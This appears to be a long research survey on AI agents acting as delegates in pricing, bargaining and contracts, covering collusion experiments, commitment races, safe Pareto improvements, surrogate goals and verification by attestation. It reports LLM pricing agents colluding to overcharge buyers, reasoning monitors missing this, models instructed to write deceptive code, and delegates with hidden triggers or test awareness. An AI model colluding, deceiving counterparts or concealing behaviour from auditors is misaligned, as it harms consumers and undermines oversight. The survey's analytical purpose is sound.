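Keppo and colleagues then told GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion, without explaining how. Two patient sellers charged $1.04, barely more than their costs. At that price, each would earn about a tenth of what it would under ordinary competition, so a firm would have a strong reason to remove the instruction. Keppo and colleagues also doubt that regulators could check whether a firm had included it.

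Warnings had less effect on other models. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) found that warning DeepSeek-V3.1 lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Huang and colleagues report that warnings are often not enough when collusion is still profitable.

Making collusion less profitable seems more reliable. Garra reduced the sellers' payoffs by the damages they could expect to owe for overcharging, which brought prices close to the competitive level. In the petrol example, suppose each station expects to lose 1 per round in damages while both keep prices high, and a station that undercuts pays nothing. Keeping prices high then earns 2 instead of 3, and the threshold rises from 0.5 to (5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = 0.75. If the expected damages are 2, high prices earn no more than competition. Adding a new competitor worked even better in Garra's tests,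 but both results come from simulations in which the penalty or the new competitor always appeared as planned.

### Buyers with delegates of their own

Buyers could use delegates too. If search becomes easier, as Shahidi and colleagues expect, a shop that cuts its price should win customers faster. Suppose this raises what a lone price-cutter earns from 5 to 7. The threshold then rises to (7 − 3)/(7 − 1), or about 0.67, which would break up some cartels, but not one in which δ is 0.93. Faster switching helps only if buyers move before the other sellers match the cut. Buyers' delegates also need prices that are easy to find and compare, and sellers' delegates can use the same prices to catch anyone who undercuts.

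Sellers may learn to exploit biases in buyers' AI delegates. *Institutional AI* cites a 2026 study by Affonso in which a shopping platform and its sellers independently learned to do this, harming consumers without any agreement. Buyers' delegates could also collude with each other. When Fish and colleagues had two models bid repeatedly in auctions, models whose instructions stressed the benefit of lower payments often bid well below what the item was worth to them. Each made an average profit of 11.5 percent of the item's value at the seller's expense, compared with 0.6 percent when the instructions stressed winning.

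None of the pricing experiments above tests whether buyers' delegates would bring prices down. In both Fish and colleagues' market and Keppo and colleagues' market, a formula sets how much buyers purchase, so the buyers can't search harder or refuse to deal.

### What competition law reaches

American and European competition law both forbid competitors to agree on prices, but they generally allow a firm to watch a competitor's prices and set its own accordingly, even if everyone ends up charging more. In Anthropic's experiment, the models did both. They privately agreed on minimum prices, which would have been illegal if the managers of competing firms had done it. They also matched prices on a public board, which would usually be legal.

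Delegates make this line harder to apply because the firms may not know that their delegates have agreed on anything. Fish and colleagues quote a 2020 article by Klein, who warned that collusion by self-learning programs might be very difficult to prosecute for this reason. They also give the example of a careful merchant who asks ChatGPT whether using it would lead to collusion, gets the answer no, and puts it in charge of prices, although the same model colluded in the researchers' experiments. Reading the models' written reasoning may not reveal collusion either. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* cites a 2026 study by Lee and Park in which such monitoring missed it.

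American officials have indicated that ignorance won't be much of an excuse. In a May 2026 speech, Daniel Glad, a senior criminal enforcement official at the US Justice Department, said that "'The model did it' is not compliance". He was talking about whether a company takes its legal duties seriously, and a speech is not a court ruling, so it doesn't follow that high prices without an agreement are now a crime.

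Authorities have a stronger case when firms share information. The Justice Department sued RealPage, which supplies rent-setting software to landlords, and reached a settlement aimed at the use of competitors' non-public information in pricing algorithms. Keppo and colleagues think their DeepSeek experiment supports this approach, because prices fell from 22 to 7 percent above the competitive level when one seller couldn't see the other's past prices. Their GPT-5-mini results weaken that argument. A ban on sharing private data also wouldn't affect sellers who match public prices.

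### Telling welcome cooperation from harmful cooperation

The oil firms at Slaughter and the sellers in Fish and colleagues' market would both gain by cooperating, but the effects on outsiders differ. The oil firms would have gained by not drilling unnecessary wells, whereas the sellers would gain $23 a round by making buyers $39 worse off.

That total is hard to calculate, but the amount sold is a clue. Price-fixing works by selling less, while a deal that saves real costs gives the parties no reason to sell less. Some deals mix the two. If shops divide up niches, as Anthropic's model proposed, each might avoid the cost of stocking everything, or each might become the only seller of something people need. An oil unit can prevent waste, but if it controls enough of the supply, it can also hold back oil to raise the price.

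Another possibility is to include the outsiders in the deal. Buyers who stand to lose $39 could pay the sellers $30 to charge competitive prices, which would leave the sellers $7 and the buyers $9 better off than under collusion. If bargaining were easy enough, buyers' delegates might arrange this. But every buyer would be tempted to let the others pay, and sellers would have a reason to threaten collusion just to collect the $30. To avoid rewarding the threat, the law would have to give buyers the right to competitive prices from the start, so that sellers who wanted to coordinate would need the buyers' consent.

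## The warning about conflict: commitments that back threats

Commitments make extortion easier because they make threats easier to believe. Sellers, for example, could threaten to collude unless buyers pay them. In the oil field, firm B could build a delegate that floods the shared reservoir unless firm A hands over most of the revenue. If A can read the delegate's rules and see that it will carry out the threat, A may do best by paying. But if A has already built a delegate that never gives in to threats, B's delegate floods the reservoir and both firms lose their oil. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, warns of this risk in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*. Delegates that can verify each other's rules may be able to avoid fights by making cooperative commitments, but verification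 also makes aggressive commitments more credible and therefore more tempting.

### Two demands that add up to 120

Suppose the two firms would earn an extra $100 million by running their leases together, but only if they agree on how to divide it. A has locked its delegate into accepting no less than $50 million, and B has locked its delegate into demanding $70 million. These demands add up to $120 million, so the deal fails and neither firm gets any of the extra money. Either firm would have done better by accepting the other's terms, which would have left A with $30 million or B with $50 million.

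Each firm had a good reason for its choice at the time. B thought there was an 80 percent chance that A's delegate was still flexible and would see B's demand. A flexible delegate would take 30 rather than nothing, so B expected an average of 0.8 × 70 = 56 from demanding 70, compared with 50 from proposing an even split. Demanding 70 gives B more on average whenever that chance is above 5/7, or about 71 percent.

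A expected that if it stayed flexible, B would lock in 70 and leave it with 30. If A locked in 50 first, B would have to accept, unless B had already committed without A knowing. A put the chance of that at 10 percent, so it expected 0.9 × 50 = 45 from locking in. That is more than the 30 it expected from staying flexible, and locking in would be better as long as the chance was below 40 percent.

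Both calculations are correct, and the firms were unlucky. Even a larger loss might not have deterred them. If the failed deal had also led to a fight that cost each firm 20, B would still have expected 52 from demanding 70, and A would have expected 43 from locking in 50.

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a similar example in its 2026 research agenda. Two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of something, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. By the time they find out, both are committed to incompatible demands.

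To avoid conflict, each delegate could add an escape clause that releases it from its demand if it learns that the other side has locked in an incompatible one. But if B knows that A's commitment has such a clause, B can lock in 70 at no risk and leave A with 30. A therefore has a reason to leave the clause out, and so does B.

### The race to commit first

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argues that this pressure could push AI systems to make commitments before they have thought them through. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences, regardless of how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and it will give in to any threat it believes unless it has a reputation to protect. Two agents like this both want to commit first. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who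 swerves loses. A driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, but if both do it at the same moment, they crash.

Committing "first" here means committing before learning about the other agent's commitment, regardless of which commitment was made earlier. An agent that already knows about the other's commitment will adapt to it, so learning about the other side can be a disadvantage.

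Agents that only want to protect themselves can end up in the same trouble. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies, but use different formulas from bargaining theory to decide what counts as bullying. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 barrels of oil a day, and B's refinery can process only 50. The Nash solution is the division with the largest product of the two sides' gains, here 50 barrels each. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, each side gets the same fraction of the most it could have received, about 67 barrels for A and 33 for B. If A's delegate fights for 67 and B's fights for 50, they go to war even though each demands only a fair share under a respectable theory.

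Kokotajlo argues that advanced AI systems might make commitments before they know enough to make good ones, even if they foresee this problem. They would all gain by learning more first, but each gains individually by committing a little sooner than the others.

People seldom carry out devastating threats, and Kokotajlo thinks this is partly because they are bad at binding themselves. As a toddler, a friend of his used to tell her parents she would hold her breath until they gave her candy, but luckily she couldn't commit to it. An AI system might commit to a threat by changing its own code. It might also be harder to retaliate against and have less reason to worry about its reputation. He adds that brutal threats and costly fights do occur among people, especially where nobody is in charge.

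These are arguments by analogy. Kokotajlo describes his claims as strong but weakly held, and he isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

### Waiting and conditional commitments

The firms in the example could avoid the clash by waiting until each can see what the other has done. But B gains by locking in 70 during the wait, so waiting works only if both firms can commit to waiting, or if neither can influence the other in the meantime.

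*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) took up the second idea in April 2025. It proposed that an AI system should avoid simulating the other side until it has made its own commitment, so that nobody can gain by committing early to influence it. Within days the writer reported a potentially fatal flaw and was left with a more modest claim, that the proposal can prevent a disaster if the two sides' demands overlap only slightly.

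A conditional commitment could reduce the damage in another way. Suppose A's delegate accepts a demand of 70 with a probability of 0.7 and refuses it otherwise. B then earns 0.7 × 70 = 49 on average from demanding 70, which is less than the 50 it would get from an even split. B therefore has no financial reason to demand 70, but if it does so because it thinks 70 is fair, the firms still reach a deal seven times out of ten. The rule can deter B only if B knows about it before committing. Otherwise, the rule still makes a fight less likely.

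Conditional rules can also be aggressive. DiGiovanni describes a program that demands everything if it can prove that the other program would eventually give in. Otherwise it accepts no less than 50 percent and fights if the other side disagrees. It would split evenly with a firm opponent and take everything from a soft one, so everyone has a reason not to look soft.

### A model without an equilibrium

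DiGiovanni's model describes how two AI systems could get into these situations. It is meant to cover any dispute over resources, including lawsuits, automated trading and diplomacy between countries with advanced AI projects. The model divides the interaction at time T, the first moment when each delegate knows which single program the other has committed to.

After T, the delegates bargain. Each credibly reports its demand and what it will do if they fail to agree, such as walking away or starting a fight. Their programs determine these reports and can respond to information about each other. Bargaining ends when the demands are compatible, or when both delegates have locked in incompatible demands and carry out their fallback plans.

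Before T, a delegate can do three things:

- **Commit.** It can restrict which programs it will use, without necessarily choosing one yet. For example, it could promise never to accept less than 50 percent, or hand its remaining decisions to a successor.
- **Open or close an information channel.** This might be a server that both sides trust, through which it learns whether the other side has made a commitment.
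- **Prepare.** It can think longer about strategy or develop better ways to make commitments.

A delegate might close a channel because what it learns could be used against it. Suppose A wants to use a sophisticated program that insists on an even split, but can't yet prove to B that it will. Until then, B is tempted to lock in 70, expecting A to see this and settle for 30. If A shows B that it has stopped listening, B can no longer expect to influence A by moving early. The chance that A accepts 30 falls below the 71 percent B needs to make demanding 70 worthwhile, so an even split becomes B's better choice. But B may close its own channel for the same reason. Both delegates then choose their programs without knowing what the other is doing, which is how the clash at 120 came about.

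For simplicity, the model assumes that every commitment is fully credible, that nobody has private information, and that only two delegates interact, so reputation plays no direct role. It also leaves out strategic choices by the developers, such as whether to train their systems to be cooperative. DiGiovanni doesn't expect private information or imperfect credibility to change which remedies are most promising. This hasn't been shown, and the oil firms' disputes over what their leases were worth suggest that private information can be a large part of the problem.

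The model also drops several assumptions that are common in work on programs that read each other. Delegates can commit at different times and in stages, and their abilities can improve along the way. They need not maximise expected payoffs or follow any particular theory of rational choice. They may also be wrong about each other's commitments, so they may not reach an equilibrium. DiGiovanni considers this one of the most important starting points for a theory of AI bargaining. A remedy therefore has to work even when the two sides' expectations conflict.

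### Changing the instructions so that nobody loses

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) proposes such a remedy. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement changes the instructions that principals give their delegates so that every principal ends up at least as well off, however the delegates then play.

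In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert with oil under it. Each appoints a delegate to decide whether to send an army or only the country's leader, and whether to demand the desert or yield it. In each cell of the table, Aliceland's payoff comes first.

| | Army, demand | Army, yield | Leader, demand | Leader, yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Army, demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
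| **Army, yield** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Leader, demand** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Leader, yield** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A country without an army gets invaded if the other has one, so both delegates raise armies. That leaves the four cells at the top left. Each delegate wants to demand the desert and have the other yield, but if both demand it, they fight a devastating war. Even brilliant delegates may fail to work out which of them should yield.

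The countries could agree to split the desert and take 1 each. But if Aliceland expects Bobbesia to back down, it expects 2 and won't accept 1, and Bobbesia may likewise expect Aliceland to back down. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add that countries may claim to expect victory even when they don't, to get better terms.

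Oesterheld and Conitzer's solution avoids the question of who would have won. The countries change their instructions so that each delegate may send only the leader. If both leaders demand the desert, the delegates must score the result as war, at −3 each, although the real payoff to each country is 1. The delegates face the same choices and scores as before, so they should demand or yield exactly when they would have with armies.

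| What the delegates choose | Real payoffs under the old instructions | Real payoffs under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Neither country can lose, because only the war row changes. In the symmetric equilibrium, each delegate makes the demand one time in four, and the average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. The countries gain more if the delegates are more aggressive, and nothing if they never clash. The countries don't have to agree on any of these probabilities.

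Each country has to make its new instructions conditional on the other country using them too. For example, each country could instruct its delegate to send the army and demand the desert if the other side's instructions don't match. A country that cheats then gets at most 0. Under fairly mild conditions, the two sets of instructions are a program equilibrium, like the pair of copy programs in the oil game.

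The argument also makes two assumptions about the delegates. The first is that they never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that removing such options doesn't change how they play. The second is that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Oesterheld and Conitzer call these assumptions fairly weak, but acknowledge that labels and context sometimes influence how people play.

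A delegate might also realise that the −3 is artificial. Suppose Aliceland's delegate gives a clash of leaders its real payoff of 1. Demanding is then always better for it, since it gets 1 instead of 0 if Bobbesia demands and 2 instead of 1 if Bobbesia yields. If Bobbesia's delegate knows this and still treats a clash as war, it yields every time, and Aliceland takes the desert. The improvement is safe only if both delegates bargain as though war were possible.

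Sometimes one principal can make such a change alone. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two robots that share a resource and disagree about which project to work on. Robot 2 guards the resource closely because Robot 1 would otherwise steal it, and this slows both of them down. Robot 1's owner can commit Robot 1 to not stealing, so that Robot 2 no longer needs to stand guard. The robots still argue over the project as before, but both owners gain. If the robots would have settled on the project that Robot 2's owner prefers, the payoff to Robot 1's owner rises from 2 to 3 and the payoff to Robot 2's owner from 4 to 5. If they would have settled on the other project, the payoff to Robot 1's owner rises from 4 to 5 and the payoff to Robot 2's owner from 2 to 3.

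### Bargaining over the improvement

The desert game has only one useful safe improvement, but other games have several, and the players can disagree over which to use. Oesterheld and Conitzer add an option in which Aliceland peacefully annexes the desert whenever both leaders demand it. Bobbesia would still prefer that to war, but it prefers the original improvement, in which a clash gives each country a payoff of 1. If each country insists on its favourite, their instructions don't match, and they may end up sending armies after all.

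Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge this difficulty, but they think a country can benefit without solving it. It can instruct its delegate to accept any safe improvement the other side proposes, as long as that improvement can't itself be safely improved. Bobbesia might then get the remedy it likes less of the two, but it would never do worse than under the old instructions. If both countries give this instruction, they need a rule for who chooses the improvement. In a symmetrical game, the symmetrical improvement is an obvious candidate.

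*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) describes a different approach, called renegotiation. Each program bargains as it otherwise would, but if the demands clash, the programs replace the failed outcome with a better one. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, this method can leave each side no worse off than if it had fully accepted the other's demand. In the example with 100 to divide, A would get at least the 30 that B's demand leaves for it, and B at least the 50 that A's demand leaves. Together they would lose at most 20 of the 100, instead of all of it.

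The last 20 is left undivided because if B received more than 50 after a clash, it would do better by demanding 70 and clashing than by accepting an even split. A would then be rewarding B for the excessive demand.

Even the smaller fallback makes high demands less risky. B now gets 70 if A gives in and 50 if it doesn't, so demanding 70 never leaves B with less than an even split would. If B would have asked for 50 without the fallback, A is worse off for having offered it. The natural solution is to offer the fallback only to a counterpart that doesn't raise its demands because of it. A then has to know what B would have demanded without the fallback. The proof by DiGiovanni and colleagues assumes that delegates can verify this precisely. It also relies on assumptions about how opponents who refuse to renegotiate would behave, and the Center on Long-Term Risk is still examining how well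 these hold up.

Another objection is that a safe improvement is guaranteed to be better only than the strategies it starts from. In the desert game, the new instructions are better than telling the delegates to play the original game as well as they can, but they may not be better than a completely different plan, such as publicly committing, before Bobbesia has appointed anyone, to take the desert.

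### Goals that exist to be threatened

A surrogate goal is a safe Pareto improvement for someone who expects to receive threats. The principal gives its delegate an extra goal that the principal doesn't care about, so that others will threaten that goal instead of something the principal does care about.

Suppose B can spend 10 to wreck A's wells, which would cost A 50, and threatens to do it unless A pays 20. A's delegate pays 70 percent of the time, and B carries out the threat the other 30 percent. On average, A loses 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 50 = 29, and B gains 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11.

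Now A gives its delegate a new goal, to prevent B from burning B's own money. The delegate gives this as much weight as preventing damage to the wells, so it pays just as often when B threatens to burn 9. If the delegate refuses, B burns the money and A's wells are safe, so A's average loss falls to 14. B's average gain rises to 11.3 because this threat costs slightly less to carry out, so B prefers it to threatening the wells.

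The surrogate goal protects A only from the damage when extortion fails, since A still pays the 20 as often as before. It also has to match the real goal closely. If the delegate paid only half the time when B threatened to burn money, B would gain 5.5 on average and would go back to threatening the wells. The new instructions in the desert game do something similar for both sides, since each delegate treats a harmless clash as if it were war.

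The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks the order of decisions may matter too. If a firm first decides how tough its delegate will be and then adopts a surrogate goal, it can choose a very tough policy knowing that its wells won't be harmed. Others would then have less reason to accept the surrogate goal. If the firm adopts the goal first and lets the delegate decide how tough to be, the delegate makes that choice while caring about the threats.

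AI developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. A developer might sensibly forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, but this could stop the system from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when it can't reach anyone. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests a narrow exception for this case. It expects advanced AI systems to use safe improvements by default, but worries that hasty early commitments could prevent this.

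### What researchers have tested

Most of this work is theory. Kokotajlo's account of commitment races is an informal argument, and DiGiovanni's model is a qualitative sketch. The results on safe Pareto improvements are proofs about idealised players, so they apply only to delegates that meet their assumptions, which real delegates may not.

In the most direct experiment, *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to make language models respond to threats to burn money exactly as they respond to ordinary threats. They compared four methods, which used prompts, further training, and scaffolding (extra software around the model). Only telling the model about the surrogate goal worked less well than training or scaffolding, and the scaffolding-based methods worked best. These results bear on whether a principal can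 give a delegate a convincing surrogate goal, but they don't show whether a rival's delegate would then switch to the harmless threat.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld ran computer experiments on randomly generated games to see how often safe improvements exist. Their delegates choose between symbols, and the principals commit in advance to the outcome of each combination. In a version of Chicken, if the principals can also pay each other, they can move every outcome halfway towards 5 each. A crash then gives each player -2 instead of -9, and an outcome of 5 for one player and 1 for the other becomes 5 and 3. Allowing payments made safe improvements substantially more common and larger in the random games. The experiments measure how widely the idea could apply, but no AI system played the games, so they don't show how delegates would behave.

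Experiments on programs that read each other have mostly used problems with less conflict, such as the coordination games and cooperative foraging task that Lin and colleagues studied. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments when safer ones are available. Its researchers say that, anecdotally, the models they have tried are mostly poor at reasoning about safe improvements, even when given a lot of background material.

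## Can one side verify what the other side's delegate will do?

The hope that delegates can make believable promises and the fear that they can make believable threats both assume that one side can check the other side's delegate. Suppose firm B in the oil game tells firm A that its delegate will pump slowly as long as A's does. Before relying on this, A needs to know which model B is running, what instructions it has, how it will behave when it has to choose, and whether B can switch it off or replace it after A has committed. A could be right about one of these and badly wrong about another.

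### Which model is running

The main tool for this is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer chip. It encrypts the data inside so that even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read or alter what is running there. When a program loads, the chip computes its fingerprint, a short code that would be different if even one character of the program had changed. The chip then signs the fingerprint with a secret key the manufacturer put there. The signed fingerprint, called an attestation, lets a customer confirm that a distant computer ran the code the customer wanted, as Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*.

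The fingerprint of B's delegate would have to cover the model's weights (its numerical settings) and its written instructions. Fortanix, a company that sells such systems, says that a fingerprint can include a model's weights and configuration. The AI company Cohere provides attestations for the main processor and for the graphics chip that runs the model, so its customers can check that the hardware is genuine, that debugging is switched off, and that the expected code is running. Apple uses the same idea in Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests from its customers' devices. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Apple publishes every version of the software to a public log, and the devices communicate only with servers whose fingerprints match an entry in it.

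Attestation doesn't have to slow a model down much. *OpenPcc* (2026) reports a test with a small language model on off-the-shelf Intel and Nvidia chips. The software added less than 10 percent to the time the graphics chip takes for one pass through the model, not counting the slowdown from the chips' own protections. B could instead use a zero-knowledge proof, which would show mathematically that a particular model produced an output, without revealing the model. But *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, puts the slowdown at several orders of magnitude, which rules it out for a large model that has to bargain in real time. ARIA suggests using secure hardware when little is at stake, and cryptography for important deals where the calculation is small or the parties can wait.

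Secure hardware offers a weaker guarantee because researchers with physical access to a server have extracted its signing keys and forged attestations that passed the standard checks. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of a company that relies on such hardware, concludes that customers still have to trust whoever runs the data centre. An attestation usually proves that a chip is genuine, but not where it is. At the time of the post, Google's cloud added no signature of its own to attestations from its protected machines, so the same software running on a chip in a basement could produce one that looked identical. Intel has designed a way for operators to sign for the chips they control, but hadn't yet released the tools.

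A would therefore have little reason to trust an attestation from a computer in B's own office. It would have more reason to trust one from a large cloud company with no interest in the oil field. The firms could also run the same program with several operators, since, according to the post, one honest operator is enough to expose a false result. That works best if the program always gives the same output for the same input.

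B could also leave the delegate unchanged and falsify its inputs. If the delegate pumps slowly unless A cheats, B can feed it false meter readings that show A cheating, and the attestation would still be valid.

### Why weights are hard to read

A fingerprint identifies a delegate without revealing how it will behave. If B's delegate is the copy program described earlier, A can read its one condition and work out what it will do in every case. But a language model chooses through a long series of multiplications and additions involving billions of weights, and no single weight contains a rule such as "defect if the other side looks weak".

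Lin and colleagues explain why A can't just feed B's weights into its own network. A's network would have to grow to take in all of B's weights, and B's would then have to grow to take in A's. Many different sets of weights also produce the same behaviour. If someone swaps two units in a layer, along with their connections, the list of weights changes but the network's answers don't. A layer of only ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. So even if B's weights differ from a trusted model's, A can't conclude from that alone that B's delegate behaves differently.

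Lin and colleagues note that no general method can determine what an arbitrary program will do, even with its code available. The firms can agree to use only short, simple programs, but no comparable restriction would make a large language model readable to A.

A could test B's delegate instead. If the delegate never defects in 1,000 independent tests, A can be about 95 percent confident that it would defect less than 0.3 percent of the time in situations like those. But B might have trained it to defect only when the oil price passes a certain level, and tests at other prices wouldn't reveal this. The delegate might also recognise that it is being tested. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a network as it produces an answer, might uncover a hidden trigger that tests miss. But its methods don't yet give a complete account of what a large model will do, so A couldn't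 be sure that the delegate had no hidden triggers.

B may also refuse to let A examine its model. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a way around this, in which the model's owner loads the encrypted model and an auditor loads encrypted tests into a protected environment. A prototype on Amazon's cloud gave the expected results at 2.2 times the cost of running the model on an ordinary processor and 21.7 times the cost of using a graphics chip. Combined with a fingerprint, such an audit could show A that it is dealing with the delegate that passed the tests, though A would still know only how the delegate behaved in those tests.

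### Delegates that write their strategies as code

B's language model could write a short program to make the decision, and A's model could read it. An attestation could confirm that this program is the one running.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested how well language models read such programs. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked each model whether a strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They ran every program to get the right answer. They also removed the comments, hid the strategies' names and, in the hardest version, replaced every name in the code with a random string, so that the models couldn't rely on names such as "Tit for Tat".

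The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time with the strategies' names hidden and 84 percent with all the names scrambled. Reasoning step by step helped most models a great deal, and raised Mistral Small's score on the original code from 40 to 80 percent. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

An accuracy of 84 percent means about 38 mistakes in 239 programs. That might be good enough in the oil game if the mistakes were random. If B's program always defects against a defector, A earns 1 by defecting, so A does better on average by cooperating if B's program has more than a one in three chance of cooperating. But B can choose which program to submit, and a dishonest firm would look for one that A's model gets wrong.

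Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner next had two copies of a language model, Kimi K2, write programs that played each other. Each contest had ten stages. At each stage, each copy saw the other's previous program and the results so far, then wrote a new program to play ten rounds. The programs could also read each other's current code. One game was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as the oil game. In the other, the Coin Game, players move around a grid and gain a point for taking a coin of their own colour, but lose 2 points whenever the opponent takes one of that colour.

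The researchers told some copies simply to earn as much as they could, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and a third group to deceive where it helped. The deceptive copies often wrote code meant to mislead the reader, but they didn't earn much more than their opponents. The copies told not to deceive lost a few points to the other types.

It is unclear how much reading the code contributed to these results. The programs inspected each other's code most at the first stage and much less afterwards, when the copies could respond to the opponent's earlier moves. Cooperation may therefore have come partly from repetition, which people can use too. The researchers also simulated a population in which the types that earned more became more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of honest copies was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones, even though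 the copies could read each other's code. In the Coin Game, copies told only to maximize their earnings took over.

Lin and colleagues used a more systematic method. While one player's program stays fixed, o4-mini writes the best reply it can for the other player, then revises it using any error messages and a record of how it performed. The players then switch roles. In one test game, both players earn 11 if they pick the best pair of actions, but they each lose 30 for certain mismatches. The programs found the best pair immediately, and they also found the best outcomes in two similar games.

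The models did worse in a task where two players had to move around a grid and pick up food together. Results varied widely and declined towards the end, and some programs had errors and wouldn't run. In all these tasks the players wanted the same thing, so neither had a reason to mislead the other. The experiments show that models can use each other's code to coordinate, but don't test whether a model can catch an opponent that is trying to cheat.

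A short program also has to handle any situation that might arise. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time as the models settled on strategies similar to tit for tat, but in the Coin Game they became more complicated. A program that limits how fast a pump runs could be short enough to check, but one that negotiates a lease probably couldn't.

### Can the principal change its mind?

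Even if A understands B's program perfectly, B might stop it the next day. An attestation can show that the software has no built-in way for B to change the instructions, but it can't keep B from switching off the computer. To bind itself, B has to put something of value where B can't get it back.

Escrow is one way to do this. Suppose each firm in the oil game leaves a deposit of 2.5 with an escrow holder and forfeits the deposit if it defects. Like the earlier contract that made a lone defector pay 2.5, this makes cooperating the better choice whatever the other firm does, and neither firm needs to know anything about the other's delegate.

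A smart contract can hold the deposits without a single trusted third party, because it runs on many computers that different people operate. B can't stop it alone, although A should check whether its creators kept the power to change the code. A smart contract can control only assets recorded on its own network, so it can move a deposit but can't turn off a pump. It also can't detect who has defected unless someone installs a reliable meter on each well. Because B can't stop the contract, B can't correct its mistakes either. If a broken meter makes it look as though B cheated, B loses its deposit.

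### Contracts that delegates write themselves

Wyse and colleagues tested what delegates do when software will enforce whatever they agree to. Their players, Red and Blue, cross a four-by-four board of coloured squares. Each move uses up a chip of the square's colour. Red starts with 14 red chips and 2 green ones, and Blue starts with 14 blue and 2 green. Players get 20 points for reaching the far corner, plus 5 for each chip left over, and nothing if they don't reach it.

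In the main version of the game, players can promise to pay for some of each other's later moves, but they can refuse when the time comes. Each player therefore has to trust the other, as a customer has to trust a builder who wants the money first. The researchers told the models to be selfish, and on average the six models broke 32 percent of these promises when they played against copies of themselves. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1 percent, while the smaller of two Qwen models broke 94 percent.

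The players could also spend up to eight messages negotiating a contract before the game began. The researchers tried three kinds:

- **Squares, in code.** The players agree who will pay for which squares. Another language model, acting as judge, turns the agreement into structured data, and both players approve it. Software then transfers the chips automatically, and a player who has run out of the promised chips scores zero.
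- **Squares, in plain language.** The negotiation itself serves as the contract. The judge rereads it at every move and decides whether it covers that move.
- **Points.** Each player promises the other up to 20 points if it reaches the goal, and software transfers them at the end.

The table gives averages over the six models. The last column covers only the 40 boards where Red could finish alone and Blue needed help.

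| Contract | Share of maximum joint score | Both reached the goal | Both did better than they could alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 60% | 0% |
| Squares, in code | 0.89 | 79% | 6% |
| Squares, in plain language | 0.75 | 57% | 9% |
| Points | 0.78 | 62% | 10% |

Only the contracts in code helped much. On the 20 boards where neither player could finish alone, both reached the goal 61 percent of the time without a contract, 79 percent with one in code, and 46 percent with one in plain language. The judge doesn't seem to have caused the difference. It made only 3 errors in the 1,155 moves it approved, though this count leaves out moves it wrongly rejected. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 squares on average, and the pair needed 4, so the players still had to make further deals. With a plain-language contract they proposed about half as many, and when they turned down a deal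 they usually reasoned that the contract already covered them.

On the boards where only Blue needed help, the contracts in code raised Blue's average score by 68 percent but made no significant difference to Red's, so Red would have had little reason to sign. Under the points contracts, Red could receive points for its help. In one negotiation GPT-4.1, playing Red, demanded 20 points and settled for 18, although each chip it gave up would lower its score by only 5. But in 90 percent of these games the players still failed to reach a result that was better for both than playing alone.

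Two comparisons suggest that enforcement made the difference. When players could swap chips on the spot, and so didn't have to rely on promises, a contract in code raised the joint score only from 0.81 to 0.84. Contracts helped most when a player faced an unreliable partner. Without a contract, GPT-4.1 averaged 0 points when it moved first against the smaller Qwen model, which kept none of its 31 promises in those games. With a contract in code, GPT-4.1 averaged 54 and Qwen's average rose from 8 to 47.

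These results fit the earlier finding by Tewolde and colleagues that contracts did best among four institutions. Marro's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes an ARIA-funded project on how language models that don't trust each other can negotiate and enforce contracts.

### Signed mandates and the courts

Most deals involve things that software can't control, so the parties rely on the law. If B's delegate had authority to act for B, a court can hold B to what the delegate agreed to, without having to predict what the delegate will do.

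A mandate is a signed statement of that authority. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, uses mandates for shopping. A user can sign one that describes what the delegate may buy and on what conditions, or one that approves a specific basket of goods at a specific price. The digital signature lets a shop or a bank check that nobody has altered the text. In October 2026 NDTV Profit relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic was looking at broader signed documents, which would verify a user's instructions and objectives and the rules the delegate must follow. The company was also reportedly considering how often delegates should ask people for guidance. Anthropic declined to comment.

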